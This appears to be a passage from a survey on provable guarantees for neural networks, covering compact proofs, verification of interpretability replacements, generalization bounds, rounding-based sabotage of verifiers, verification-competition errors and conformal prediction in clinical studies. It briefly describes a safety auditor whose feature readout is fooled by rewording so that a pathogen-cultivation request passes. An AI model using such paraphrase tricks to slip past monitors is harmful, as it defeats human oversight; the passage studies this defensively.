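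The first shortcut relies on attention being a weighted average. Take the input 12, 50, 31, 20, where the last number has a special role because the model answers from its position. Consider inputs that end in 20 and have 50 in at least one of the other places. Suppose the model correctly answers 50 whenever those other places contain only 50, 20 and 12, or only 50, 20 and 31. It must then also answer 50 when 12 and 31 appear together, because that result is a mixture of the others. The proof therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers, which takes about four million times less computation.

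Shorter proofs use more of the explanation. For example, they treat all numbers well below the largest as one group, since these get little attention. The proof has to assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations, roughly | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
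| Also group the smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared inputs | 2 million | 34.9% |

The correction in the third row deals with a problem like the x − x example in the first section. When two parts of the calculation depend on the same number, taking the worst case for each part separately may give that number two different values. Moving the number's average effect from one part to the other removes much of this error and doubles the proved accuracy with almost no extra computation.

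Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of similar length, the bound was tighter for models whose attention followed the simple rule more closely. The relationship was loose, but it suggests that compact proofs, besides providing safety guarantees, can measure how much of a model's behaviour an explanation captures.

The main obstacle is that small unexplained errors accumulate. The simple rule accounts for nearly all of the table of attention scores, whose main component is about 620 times as large as the next. However, the model computes that table by multiplying several others. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of those separately and assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the resulting bound on accuracy trivial.

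In practice the errors mostly cancel, but a proof can rely on this only if it shows that they do. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors cancel in large networks. They suggest arguing from typical errors instead, which would give up the worst-case guarantee.

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares four interpretability methods using criteria from the philosophy of science, such as accuracy and simplicity, and finds compact proofs promising. Jaburi contributed the text of one proof in the 2024 paper. The argument is about what makes a good explanation, so it does not establish whether compact proofs can scale beyond toy models.

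### Proofs about explanations of real models

Researchers have also tried to prove narrower claims about GPT-2. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces one of GPT-2's mechanisms with a small symbolic program, then adjusts the rest of the model under constraints that stop it from bypassing the program. The paper verifies that the resulting three-connection mechanism matches the intended program on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, that every connection is necessary, and that the mechanism's choices stay the same under small continuous changes to the model's internal numbers. These results apply to the altered model, not to GPT-2 as OpenAI released it.

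The most direct proofs about the original GPT-2 concern its first layer, where Zhang and colleagues can bound attention without sampling. A layer contains several attention units, called heads, and earlier researchers had identified two in this layer that detect repeated words. On 60 sentences with a repeated name, one head behaved as expected every time and the other did so 36 times. Using their method, Zhang and colleagues proved that the first head's main target stayed the same on all 60 sentences when the embeddings could change by up to 0.0005, but they could prove this on only one sentence for the second head. A failed proof doesn't show that the target can change, but the method's results for this layer were generally close to those of attacks, so the difference between the heads is probably real.

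Many interpretations describe a substitute for the model. Researchers train a replacement network to imitate part of a layer while using only a few active units, called features, which are easier to label. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives an example in which a safety auditor reads the features for a sentence about cultivating a pathogen and blocks the request. After a small change of wording, the strongest features describe workplace culture, and the auditor lets the request through.

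One study tested replacement networks for five model families, including GPT-2, Gemma and Llama, by comparing the 20 strongest features before and after a paraphrase. In GPT-2's worst layer, swapping one word for a synonym left an overlap equivalent to about eight or nine of the 20 features for one type of replacement network, and 16 or 17 for another. When a language model rewrote the whole sentence, the figures fell to about two and 11. Some features may have changed because GPT-2's own calculation did, not because the replacement networks were wrong, since GPT-2 changed its prediction for the next token after 21% of the single-synonym swaps.

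For each layer, Ladner and Althoff collected the internal values produced by various paraphrases, enclosed them in a continuous region, and used a verifier to prove an upper bound on the difference between the layer and its replacement anywhere in that region. At layer 1 of GPT-2, the typical bound for one type of replacement network was below 1 for each value. Paraphrasing alone changed the model's own values by similar amounts, so even this bound allows a considerable mismatch.

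The limits were larger in later layers, where attacks also found larger actual differences. Those counterexamples are the evidence against the replacement networks, because a large limit could simply mean that the verifier was imprecise. The proofs establish an upper bound on the mismatch.

Retraining one replacement network to make verification easier cut the proved limit by about 90%. Even then, Ladner and Althoff could prove for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that they would stay among the strongest throughout the region. They attribute this mainly to GPT-2's own sensitivity to rewording.

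None of these proofs covers the path from a sentence to an interpretation. Ladner and Althoff built each layer's region from samples, so a paraphrase they did not try could produce numbers outside it. They propose linking the layers by proving that all of a layer's possible outputs fall within the region verified for the next. Their current regions are too small for this, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2.

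### Bounds on average error

Proofs about billion-parameter models do exist, but they concern average error. A generalization bound limits how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. One kind of bound depends on how far someone can compress the model. There are relatively few short descriptions, so a model with a short description is unlikely to have fitted its training examples by luck. If a model compresses to L bits and has n independent training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

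true error rate ≤ training error rate + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

For example, suppose a classifier compresses to 1,000 bits and makes errors on 5% of 10,000 training examples. With 95% confidence, its true error rate is at most 23.7%. If it compressed only to 100,000 bits, the limit would be above 100% and therefore uninformative. This usually happens with large networks, which have far too many parameters for the formula to give a useful limit.

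Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, adapt the idea to language models. They measure error by the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, in nats. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of 13.5%. In their example, a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 20 training tokens per parameter, and a compressed size of 3 bits per parameter can have a loss on new tokens at most about 1.8 nats above its training loss.

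If the training loss is 2, the bound is 3.8 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of 2.2% per token. Guessing at random would give each token a probability of 0.002% and a loss of about 11 nats. The bound is loose, but it proves that the model has learned much more than its training text.

Better compression tightens the bound. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) trains a "student" model on text that the student generates itself, with a "teacher" model selecting the samples. Anyone who has the list of selections can repeat the training and recover the student, so the list is a compressed description of the student. Each selection takes few bits when the two models nearly agree. This brings the compressed size to around 1 bit per parameter, which would lower the limit in the example above from 1.8 to about 0.7 nats.

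Qiu and colleagues compared their bounds with those from an idealized version of the earlier approach, which assumes that storing each parameter in 4 bits loses no accuracy. Real models lose some accuracy when compressed this way, so the comparison favours the earlier approach. The new bounds were still tighter for models trained on web text with 20 tokens per parameter. They used a proved limit on the expected length of the compressed descriptions instead of writing them out, which could take far too long.

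These bounds get tighter for larger models when the amount of training text grows in proportion to the number of parameters. This supports one explanation of why large models do well on new text despite having so many parameters, which is that what they learn takes up less space relative to the data as the models grow.

The theorem takes the preceding text from the training data and bounds error only over the ways that text might have continued, which is narrower than error on new data in general. If the training data contain "The patient was given", the bound covers other possible next words after that passage, but not a passage that never appeared in training. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that the loss on natural text may matter less than the quality of what a model writes.

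Another limitation, which *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out, is that the bounds apply only to the compressed model. Finzi and colleagues' bound covers a version with less precise parameters and slightly smoothed predictions, and Qiu and colleagues' bound covers the student rather than the teacher. An operator who uses the original model gets no guarantee from either bound.

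A low average loss does not rule out rare, serious failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in a million, that barely changes its average loss over billions of tokens. A developer who only needs the average loss on new text can measure it on documents held back from training, which usually gives a much tighter estimate than a proven bound and also covers new passages.

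## Tests of the certificates: numerical errors and misleading specifications

A certificate can be false, meaning that the network violates the stated property somewhere in the stated region. It can also be true but misleading, when the stated property is not the one the user cares about. Researchers have found both problems, and the remedies have little in common.

### Rounding in the deployed network

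Most proofs treat a network's calculations as exact, but computers round. The common 32-bit number format can store 16,777,216 and 16,777,218 but not 16,777,217. A computer using this format correctly gets 2 for the sum 1 + 1 + 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 if it adds from left to right. If it starts with 16,777,216 and adds the ones separately before subtracting, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. The 64-bit format gives 2 in either order.

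Networks add up thousands of numbers at a time, in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how many inputs the computer processes together. The order can also change between runs, so the same network can give slightly different outputs for the same input.

Two studies from 2021 exploited rounding errors to make verifiers' guarantees fail. Jia and Rinard used a difference in numerical precision between the verifier and the network it analysed. Zombori and colleagues used rounding in the optimisation software that some complete verifiers run. Verifiers that calculate with ranges can avoid this second kind of error by always rounding the lower end of each range down and the upper end up.

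Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that even these careful verifiers can be wrong about a deployed network. For example, a verifier that adds the sum above from left to right never has to round, so its range for the result contains only 2. That range is correct for exact arithmetic, but it leaves out the 0 that another order produces.

They tested this with digit classifiers that contained a hidden switch, which responded to the precision or order of the arithmetic rather than to the image. Accuracy was 98.11% with the switch off and 0.11% with it on. They ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on 100 images. A verifier that allowed for every way of running the network would have certified none of them. All ten configurations certified at least one image for the switch based on precision and for the hardest of three switches based on order. However,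 the latter switch never turned on in any of the eight computing environments they tried, so that result shows a gap in the proofs rather than an observed failure.

Because these networks were sabotaged, it is unclear how much rounding matters for ordinary ones. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) studied a certifier that issues Lipschitz certificates, which use a limit on how fast a network's scores can change. The certifier calculates with exact fractions, and its developers had formally verified its code, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network.

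For three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only at distances of about two millionths or less. At the distances normally used to evaluate these networks (0.141 to 0.3), a search found none. Murray then tampered with the weights so that rounding errors grew about a million times larger. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates were false. For the other two classifiers, at least 2.5% and 7.9% were false.

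Rounding is therefore a small risk when users train the network themselves, at least for networks like these. The risk is serious when the network comes from an untrusted source, because a certifier that assumes exact arithmetic cannot distinguish the sabotaged classifier from the ordinary one.

### Proofs about the network that runs

A certifier can allow for rounding by requiring a larger gap between the scores. In the earlier Lipschitz example, a gap of 1.4 gave a radius of 0.99. If rounding can change the gap by up to 0.01 in total, the certifier subtracts that first and gets a radius of 0.98. If tampering has raised the possible change to 2, the certifier can't issue a certificate, because the change could exceed the gap.

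The difficult part is proving a bound on the rounding error that holds for every input in the region, which Murray does layer by layer. The resulting certifier rejected every certificate that the search had shown to be false, and took only milliseconds per input. It reduced certified accuracy only slightly on most of the networks tested. The exception was a classifier of small colour photographs, where measuring the rounding error with a higher-precision run recovered most of the loss. The proof assistant Rocq has checked the theory, but the program that issues the certificates is separate and unverified.

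Quantization changes a network much more than ordinary rounding does, because it replaces the network's numbers with small integers. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) proves limits on how far a quantized network's outputs can be from the original's anywhere in a region of inputs. Such a limit can extend a proof about one network to the other. For example, if the original's top score leads by at least 1.4 throughout the region and quantization changes each score by at most 0.3, the quantized network's top score still leads by at least 0.8.

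On the aircraft-advisory networks, the more precise method gave limits about 70–85% narrower than an earlier method for the two smallest input regions, but the earlier method did better for larger regions. Verifiers can also analyse a quantized network directly, but exact methods are slow. An advantage of integers is that adding them gives the same total in any order, provided the total is not too large to store.

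A user may also need evidence that an operator is running the verified network. *TAO* (2025) describes a way to check the operator's results while allowing for differences that rounding could explain. It judges those differences using both proved limits and measured errors, and traces any dispute to a single operation. This check would probably not catch Murray's sabotaged classifiers, since their failures come from ordinary rounding.

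### Benchmarks with known answers

Verifiers are complicated programs, so false certificates can also come from bugs. These bugs are hard to notice because a false certificate looks the same as a correct one until someone finds a counterexample. In the 2023 verification competition, the verifier Marabou reported every property in a benchmark of small transformers as proved, but the result later turned out to be unsound.

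For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) created test cases with planted counterexamples. They trained 26 small networks to give a wrong label at chosen points and correct labels at the points that attacks usually find. They discarded every planted counterexample that strong attacks could still find, which left 206. In the two networks they examined more closely, the planted points were on average less than 0.001 away from inputs with the correct label, although the input regions being verified extended 0.2 or 0.5 in each direction. A verifier that declares the property proved in any of these cases must have a bug.

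The benchmark exposed bugs in three of the four verifiers tested: alpha-beta-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. The first two relied on the same software library, which mishandled average pooling, a step that replaces each small window of an image with its average, by assuming that the distance from one window to the next always equalled the window's width. The library's developers have fixed the bug. Before the fix, it could have led both verifiers to the same incorrect proof, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

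The 2023 version of Marabou reported the property as proved in 29 of 30 cases from three networks. Its developers suspect a problem in how it works with an external solver, but the cause is unknown.

Kaulen and colleagues report that every case in the competition's 2025 version of this benchmark had a counterexample. A developer who knew this could therefore avoid errors by never declaring a property proved. The 2026 version mixes true and false properties.

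Another test, SAT ReLU, uses the logical formulas mentioned in the section on computer proofs. Each network input stands for a variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The network's first output reaches 1 only if the inputs make the formula true, and its second output rules out input values between 0 and 1. A counterexample is therefore an assignment that makes the formula true. The benchmark's creator knew in advance that exactly 50 of the 100 formulas have such an assignment.

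### Wrong verdicts in the 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues report penalties for eight of the 13 verifiers in the regular track.

| Verifier | Penalised verdicts | Accepted verdicts | Main source of the penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 | Sentence classifiers (661) |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 | Sentence classifiers (86) |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 | Sentence classifiers (54) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 | SAT ReLU (14) |
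| ACT | 10 | 1,558 | Slanted digits (7) |
| SobolBox | 2 | 559 | Generated road images (2) |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 | SAT ReLU (1) |
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 | SoundnessBench (1) |

These penalties cover both false proofs and verdicts that a property fails for which the verifier supplied no valid counterexample. Agate, an early-stage tool, had a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. It received 661 penalties on the sentence classifiers, where 662 properties fail, so it had probably found most of the failures but reported them incorrectly. The published totals for NeuralSAT do not separate the two kinds of error. If all 94 of its penalties were for false proofs, they would make up about 5% of the properties it declared proved.

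Each penalty cancelled 15 correct answers. On the sentence classifiers, NeuralSAT gave 963 correct answers, but its 86 penalties reduced its score there to zero, which kept it out of third place overall.

The penalties can also miss false proofs, because the organisers penalise a "proved" verdict only if another verifier finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples a network's outputs and searches for extreme values, and its developer acknowledges that its "proved" verdicts are unsound. It still received credit for 204 of these verdicts and only two penalties. Other verifiers proved most of these properties, so those are true, but SobolBox had not proved any of them.

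ACT's result on the transformer benchmark deserves particular suspicion. ACT reported proving all 200 properties, while alpha-beta-CROWN proved 123 and no other verifier proved more than 111. ACT received no penalty because nobody found a counterexample, but the benchmark's creators had removed cases where attacks succeed. ACT may have a better method for transformers, but Marabou's perfect score on a similar benchmark in 2023 looked just as good.

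Rounding also complicates checking counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples whose inputs or outputs missed the specification by a small tolerance, so one verifier could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, the input must lie exactly within the specified region, and the organisers calculate the output with fixed reference software.

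Suppose a property says that the output stays below 2. If the reference output is 2 or more, the counterexample is valid and refutes any rival's proof of the property. If the reference output is 1.99995, within the tolerance of 0.0001, the verifier gets full points but its rivals lose none. The reference software also rounds, so a different version could give a different answer in borderline cases.

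### Proofs that a simple program can check

Some verifiers produce a proof that a separate program can check. For example, for the small network from the section on computer proofs, the proof that the output never exceeds 1.5 has one case for each order of the two inputs. In the case where x1 is at least x2, the output is x1 − x2, which is at most 1 because x1 is at most 1 and x2 is at least 0.

The checker confirms that the two cases cover every input, that each inequality follows from the network or the region, and that the inequalities add up to the stated bound. It can do this with exact fractions and without a sophisticated search.

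The verifier may have found the proof using rounded arithmetic and badly written code, but a correct checker rejects the proof if it is wrong. The user then gets no certificate instead of a false one. This check would be especially valuable for a verifier like Vibecheck, whose code was mostly written by AI. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring checkable proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

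The main drawback is the proof's size, because it needs an entry for every branch. Zhou and colleagues also note that existing proof-producing methods work only with a specific verifier, so they cannot be used to test most other verifiers. Unless the checker's rules account for rounding, a checked proof applies only to the network in exact arithmetic.

### True certificates about the wrong property

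When a certified system fails in use, its operator should first check whether the input was in the certified region. If it was and the output broke the property, either the certificate is false or the operator is running a different network from the one that was certified. Better arithmetic, tests with known answers and checkable proofs can help in this case. If the input was outside the region, or the output had the stated property and was still wrong, the specification needs to change, because a better verifier would only prove the same unhelpful statement.

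In 2020, Amin Ghiasi, Ali Shafahi and Tom Goldstein altered photographs with smooth changes in colour and shading. The changes were large when added up over all the pixels, but the subjects were still easy to recognise. Certified image classifiers gave the altered photographs wrong labels, and the certification methods issued strong certificates for those labels.

The certificates were true. Each altered photograph was outside the radius certified for the original, and the altered photograph's certificate guaranteed only that similar images would get the same wrong label. A large certified radius is therefore no evidence that a label is correct or that nobody has tampered with the image.

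Distance between pixel values is also a poor guide to how much a change matters. Suppose a system reads doses from colour photographs of prescriptions, each 224 pixels wide and high. Erasing a black decimal point two pixels wide and high turns 1.5 mg into 15 mg and moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 3.5. Brightening the whole photograph by three steps out of 255 changes nothing important but moves it about 4.6. A larger certified radius can therefore make this system more dangerous, because a radius that covers the brightening also covers the missing decimal point, and the system would have to read both doses as the same.

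Text specifications have similar problems, as the earlier example of "effective" and "ineffective" showed. For the competition's sentence classifiers, each specification covers a box around the embeddings of a sentence's rewordings, some of which a language model wrote. If a rewording changes the sentence's meaning, the specification can require the wrong class for that rewording. The box may also contain the embedding of another sentence with a different meaning, and a proof would then guarantee a mistake on that sentence.

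One remedy is to define the region by changes that should preserve the meaning. In a competition benchmark with handwritten digits, a second network generates slanted versions of each digit, and the classifier must label all of them correctly. Six verifiers settled all 72 cases, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples. Another benchmark generates road images with a car at a chosen distance and checks that a network's estimate stays close to that distance. Both specifications are closer to what a user wants than a limit on pixel changes, but they assume that the generated images resemble real ones.

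Before verification, developers can also show people a sample of inputs from the region. If a pharmacist reads a different dose in one of the images, the specification is wrong, and a verifier would not have detected the error.

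## Use in medicine and aviation, and experiments with people

A certificate can be true and still not help the person who relies on it. Evidence that it helps varies widely in strength. In a retrospective test, researchers run a method on stored records whose outcomes they know. In a prospective trial, doctors use the method on new patients, and researchers compare the results with ordinary care. Records of routine use become available only after hospitals adopt the method. The medical studies of conformal prediction discussed here are all retrospective, so they measure how often the prediction sets contained the correct answer, but not whether using them improved any patient's treatment.

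### Referring doubtful cases to a doctor

A prediction set can help a hospital decide which cases need a doctor's attention. If the set contains one diagnosis, the system gives that answer. If it contains several diagnoses or none, the system refers the case to a doctor.

*Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (2022) tested conformal prediction on prostate biopsies. The researchers trained a system on 7,788 biopsies from 1,192 men and tested it on biopsies from 676 others. Without conformal prediction, the system made 14 errors in 794 predictions about whether cancer was present. With it, the system made one error and flagged 175 predictions (22%) as unreliable. Any sensible rule for referring cases would probably have avoided some of these errors, and simply referring the 175 least confident predictions might have avoided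 most of them.

In the prostate study, the benefit was smaller for atypical prostate tissue. Errors fell from 44 (25%) to three (2%), but the system flagged 80% of its predictions. Three of the roughly 36 unflagged predictions, or about one in 12, were therefore wrong. Samples of 10 to 49 cases were also enough for the method to detect systematic differences in data from another laboratory or scanner.

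TRUECAM, a more recent framework for cancer diagnosis, uses conformal prediction, detects images outside the model's scope, and removes image regions that are too ambiguous to judge. PolyU (2026), a news release from the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, reports that in computational experiments on several cancer datasets, models with TRUECAM were more accurate, robust and fair than the same models without it. Because TRUECAM does three things at once, it is unclear how much conformal prediction contributed to the overall gain in accuracy. For a coverage guarantee to hold, the developer has to filter the calibration cases in the same way as new ones, and the guarantee then applies only to cases that pass the filter.

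### Dose intervals in radiotherapy

A radiotherapy plan sets a dose for every part of the treated area, so the correct answer for each patient is a map of doses. In *A First Application of Split Conformal Prediction for Dose Prediction*, Brodeur, Charest and Archambault (2026) trained 16 networks to predict this map for people with head and neck cancer, and averaged their predictions. The researchers kept 100 of the 340 patients out of training, split those 100 at random into 50 for calibration and 50 for testing, and repeated this 25 times.

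The map is made up of small cubes called voxels. Voxels from the same patient resemble one another more than they resemble other patients' voxels, so voxels from different patients are not exchangeable. Brodeur and colleagues therefore gave each patient a single score. In the strict version, the score is the largest error anywhere in the patient's body, and the intervals are guaranteed to contain the true dose at every voxel for 90% of patients. In the looser version, the score is the error that 90% of the patient's voxels stay within, so under the guarantee the intervals can miss the true dose at a tenth of the voxels.

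Average coverage was between 89% and 91% in every version, as the theorem predicts. But the intervals were often too wide to be useful. In the strict version, their typical width ranged from 23 to 80 gray (Gy, the unit of radiation dose), depending on the region of the body and the scoring method. The researchers limited all predictions to between 0 and 80 Gy, so an 80 Gy interval includes every allowed value. In the looser version, typical widths ranged from 8 to 19 Gy. The narrowest intervals were in the regions the radiation targets, where the prescribed doses were 56, 63 and 70 Gy. Even an 8 Gy interval is wider than the 7 Gy gap between these doses.

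The looser guarantee also doesn't limit where the misses fall, so they could all be in one vulnerable organ. Brodeur and colleagues therefore also calibrated separately for the target regions, the organs at risk and the rest of the body, which gave each its own guarantee. With the simplest score, this also cut the typical interval width in the target regions from 17.9 to 8.6 Gy. But the organs at risk still formed a single group, so the intervals could be wrong for most of a small organ and still meet the required coverage if they were right for enough of the others.

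The intervals are wide partly because the specification takes the "true" dose from a patient's reference plan, although doctors might have accepted several other plans. For example, one plan might spare the left salivary gland and give the right one a high dose, while another does the reverse. Intervals that cover both plans must include low and high doses for each gland, so they also allow a plan that gives both glands a high dose, which no doctor would accept. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that future guarantees cover clinically meaningful properties of the whole plan instead of individual voxels.

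They also suggest using the intervals to identify patients whose plans need a closer look, but did not test this. A clinic that tried it would need more than 50 calibration patients, because with 50 independent patients, about one calibration in nine gives coverage below 85%.

### New hospitals and rare outcomes

Coverage can fall sharply when a model is used on a different group of patients. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models that predict chronic kidney disease. Their prediction sets had a coverage target of 90% and reached 97% on data like those used for calibration, but only 22% to 25% on records from MIMIC, a large hospital database. Two of the models still gave a single answer for at least 99% of the MIMIC patients, so their predictions looked certain, but about three in four were wrong.

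The paper argues that such a drop is useful because it immediately warns the operator that the model no longer suits its patients. The operator gets this immediate warning only if the correct diagnoses are already known, and they can take months to confirm.

Prediction sets can also come close to their coverage target on average at new hospitals and still fail badly for some patients. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) used 106,488 intensive-care records from 82 hospitals to predict which patients would die in hospital. Models were trained, calibrated and tested at different hospitals. With one model, the sets contained the true outcome for 89.5% of patients, against a target of 90%, but only 16.1% of the patients who died had a set that included death.

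The two figures are compatible because fewer than 11% of the patients died, so a system that predicted survival for everyone would have had more than 89% coverage. You and colleagues also multiplied every patient's predicted odds of death by four and recalibrated. This did not change the patients' ranking by predicted risk, but it raised coverage among those who died to 59.3%. Overall coverage stayed between 89% and 90%, so a hospital that monitored only this figure would not have noticed any difference.

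Calibrating separately by outcome and predicted risk raised coverage among patients who died to 90.8%, mostly by including both survival and death in the prediction sets. This happened for 63.7% of all patients, and a set that includes both does not tell a doctor which outcome to expect.

Combining results from many hospitals can hide failures too. You et al. tested a method that sets separate thresholds for patients with and without a particular measurement on record. When they pooled all the test hospitals, the method cut the larger of the two groups' deviations from 90% coverage from 4.0 to 2.1 percentage points for one model. When they measured the deviation at each hospital and averaged the results, the improvement was only about half a point. Most of the pooled improvement had come from coverage shortfalls at some hospitals cancelling out excesses at others.

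Rare outcomes also limit what anyone can certify. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) concerns severe errors in the actions that follow from a prediction set, and tests its method on three kinds of medical image. The data were sufficient to certify a 5% limit on such errors for COVID-19 images and skin lesions, but not for the third kind. None of the three datasets had enough severe cases to certify a 1% limit, even if there had been no errors. By the rule of three, certifying 1% at 95% confidence takes about 300 severe cases without an error, and certifying several claims at once takes more.

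### Proofs about aircraft equipment

In aviation, unlike in medicine, the proposed guarantees are mostly computer proofs about networks. In 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace published the results of a joint project on formal methods, mathematical techniques that include neural-network verifiers. They used the example of a network that estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical bearing from a series of sensor readings, so that an airline can replace the bearing before it fails.

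Two natural properties to prove about such a network are stability, meaning that a small error in the readings changes the estimate only slightly, and monotonicity, meaning that signs of greater wear never increase the estimated life. Proofs of these properties would help convince an engineer that the network behaves sensibly between the test cases. A manufacturer would still need data from real bearings to check that the estimates are correct, because a network that always predicted 500 hours would also be stable and monotone.

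EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning discusses formal methods as one possible source of evidence, alongside testing and checks on the training data, so a proof about a network would be one part of an application for approval. The ACAS Xu proofs described earlier are further from practice because they concern only prototype networks.

### Whether prediction sets improve decisions

A prediction set usually leaves the final choice to a person. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested whether seeing such a set helps. In their main experiment, 450 paid volunteers each did one of three tasks: naming objects in photographs that appeared for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in online comments, or classifying names in sentences. Each task had three groups of 50 people: one got no help, one saw the model's three most likely answers,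 and one saw conformal prediction sets. The researchers chose the coverage target so that the sets would contain the right answer about as often as the lists of three.

The effect sizes in the table are differences in average accuracy divided by the typical spread between participants. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 is a large one.

| Task | Prediction sets compared with no help | Prediction sets compared with three answers | Three answers compared with no help |
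|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photographs | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 (not significant) |
| Emotions in comments | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Names in sentences | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

On the emotion task, average accuracy was 59.1% with prediction sets and 55.4% with three answers. The sets had no consistent effect on speed.

Unlike the fixed lists, the sets varied in size, so people could see when the model was uncertain. They were also shorter, with an average of 1.7 to 2.5 answers instead of three. The experiment cannot fully separate the effects of these two advantages. In a follow-up with another 50 people, accuracy on the emotion task was 56.9% with less efficient sets, which averaged 2.8 answers. This suggests that much of the benefit depends on keeping the sets small.

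On two of the three tasks, the model alone was more accurate than people using prediction sets. Its top answer on the emotion task was right 67.2% of the time, so someone who cared only about accuracy would have done better to accept that answer every time. Prediction sets make more sense when a person must make the decision or has relevant information that the model lacks.

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, found more mixed results on a harder task. They recruited 600 people to label 16 photographs each, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. A quarter of the participants saw no predictions. The others saw the model's top answer with its confidence, its top ten answers with their confidence, or a prediction set with a 95% coverage target. Overall accuracy was 41% without predictions, 63% with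 the top answer, 64% with the top ten and 66% with prediction sets.

The three kinds of help differed little overall, but their results varied widely between types of image. Twelve of the 16 photographs had heavy blur, snow or frost added, which made them unlike the calibration images. On the easier of these, people were right 90% of the time with the top answer, 86% with the top ten and 80% with prediction sets. The order changed for the harder photographs, as the table shows.

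| Hard altered images | No predictions | Top answer | Top ten answers | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller sets (30 labels on average): people's accuracy | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Smaller sets: display contained the right label | – | 0% | 60% | 90% |
| Larger sets (91 labels on average): people's accuracy | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |
| Larger sets: display contained the right label | – | 10% | 20% | 90% |

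The top-ten lists did worst on the images with larger prediction sets, probably because people trusted lists that usually lacked the right label. The prediction sets grew and so usually included it, but a set of 91 labels was no better than no help. The sets' 90% coverage on these images was partly luck, since the theorem did not apply to altered photographs. Zhang and colleagues do not know whether people would still benefit if coverage fell further.

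People can choose the wrong label even when the prediction set contains the right one. When people with prediction sets mislabelled the harder unaltered photographs, the set contained the right label 60% of the time. Accuracy on these photographs was 74% with smaller sets and 53% with larger ones, although the larger sets also went with more difficult images.

### Unequal benefits

Developers often try to make prediction sets fair by giving each group of people the same coverage. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested whether this makes the benefits more equal. They recruited another 600 participants for three tasks, with 50 in each condition. They grouped the people shown or heard in the tasks, not the participants. For example, in one task participants guessed people's occupations from photographs, and the researchers compared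 how much prediction sets helped with photographs of older and younger people.

Participants got either no help or one of three kinds of prediction set. The first kind had a chosen average size and no conformal guarantee. The second used a single conformal threshold for everyone, and the third used a separate threshold for each group to equalize coverage. The table compares the factors by which the sets improved the odds of a right answer for the groups that benefited most and least. A value of 1 means all groups benefited equally, and 1.5 means the factor was 50% higher for the group that benefited most than for the group that benefited least.

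| Task and groups | Chosen average size | Single threshold | Equal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation from a photograph, by age | 1.11 | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Occupation from a biography, by gender | 1.34 | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Emotion from a voice, by gender | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.28 |

On all three tasks, equalizing coverage made the benefits less equal than using a single threshold did. On the photographs, equalizing coverage raised the odds of a right answer by 37% for younger people and lowered them by 9% for older people, though the drop could be due to chance.

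The likely reason is that raising coverage for the groups that were harder for the model meant adding more answers to their sets, which made the sets less helpful. On the photographs, the largest difference in average set size between age groups rose from 0.75 to 3.16 answers. Across the experiments, unequal benefits were associated with differences in set size but showed no clear relationship with differences in coverage.

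Cresswell and colleagues conclude that developers should equalize set sizes instead. The evidence is suggestive, because the comparisons between methods are descriptive and the largest gap among four age groups would exceed 1 by chance alone. The advice could also be dangerous in a clinic. In the earlier example of adults and children, equal set sizes might leave children with only 70% coverage, and a doctor who relied on the sets could miss the correct diagnosis for the other 30%. The volunteers in the experiment could choose any answer, and every mistake counted equally.

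### What people make of coverage and set size

The experiments give only indirect evidence on whether people mistake average coverage for each set's chance of containing the right answer. In the first study by Cresswell and colleagues, participants knew the coverage rate and chose an answer from the set almost exactly that often. On the emotion task, for example, both rates were 92%. The researchers suggest that varying set sizes may help people judge when to trust a set.

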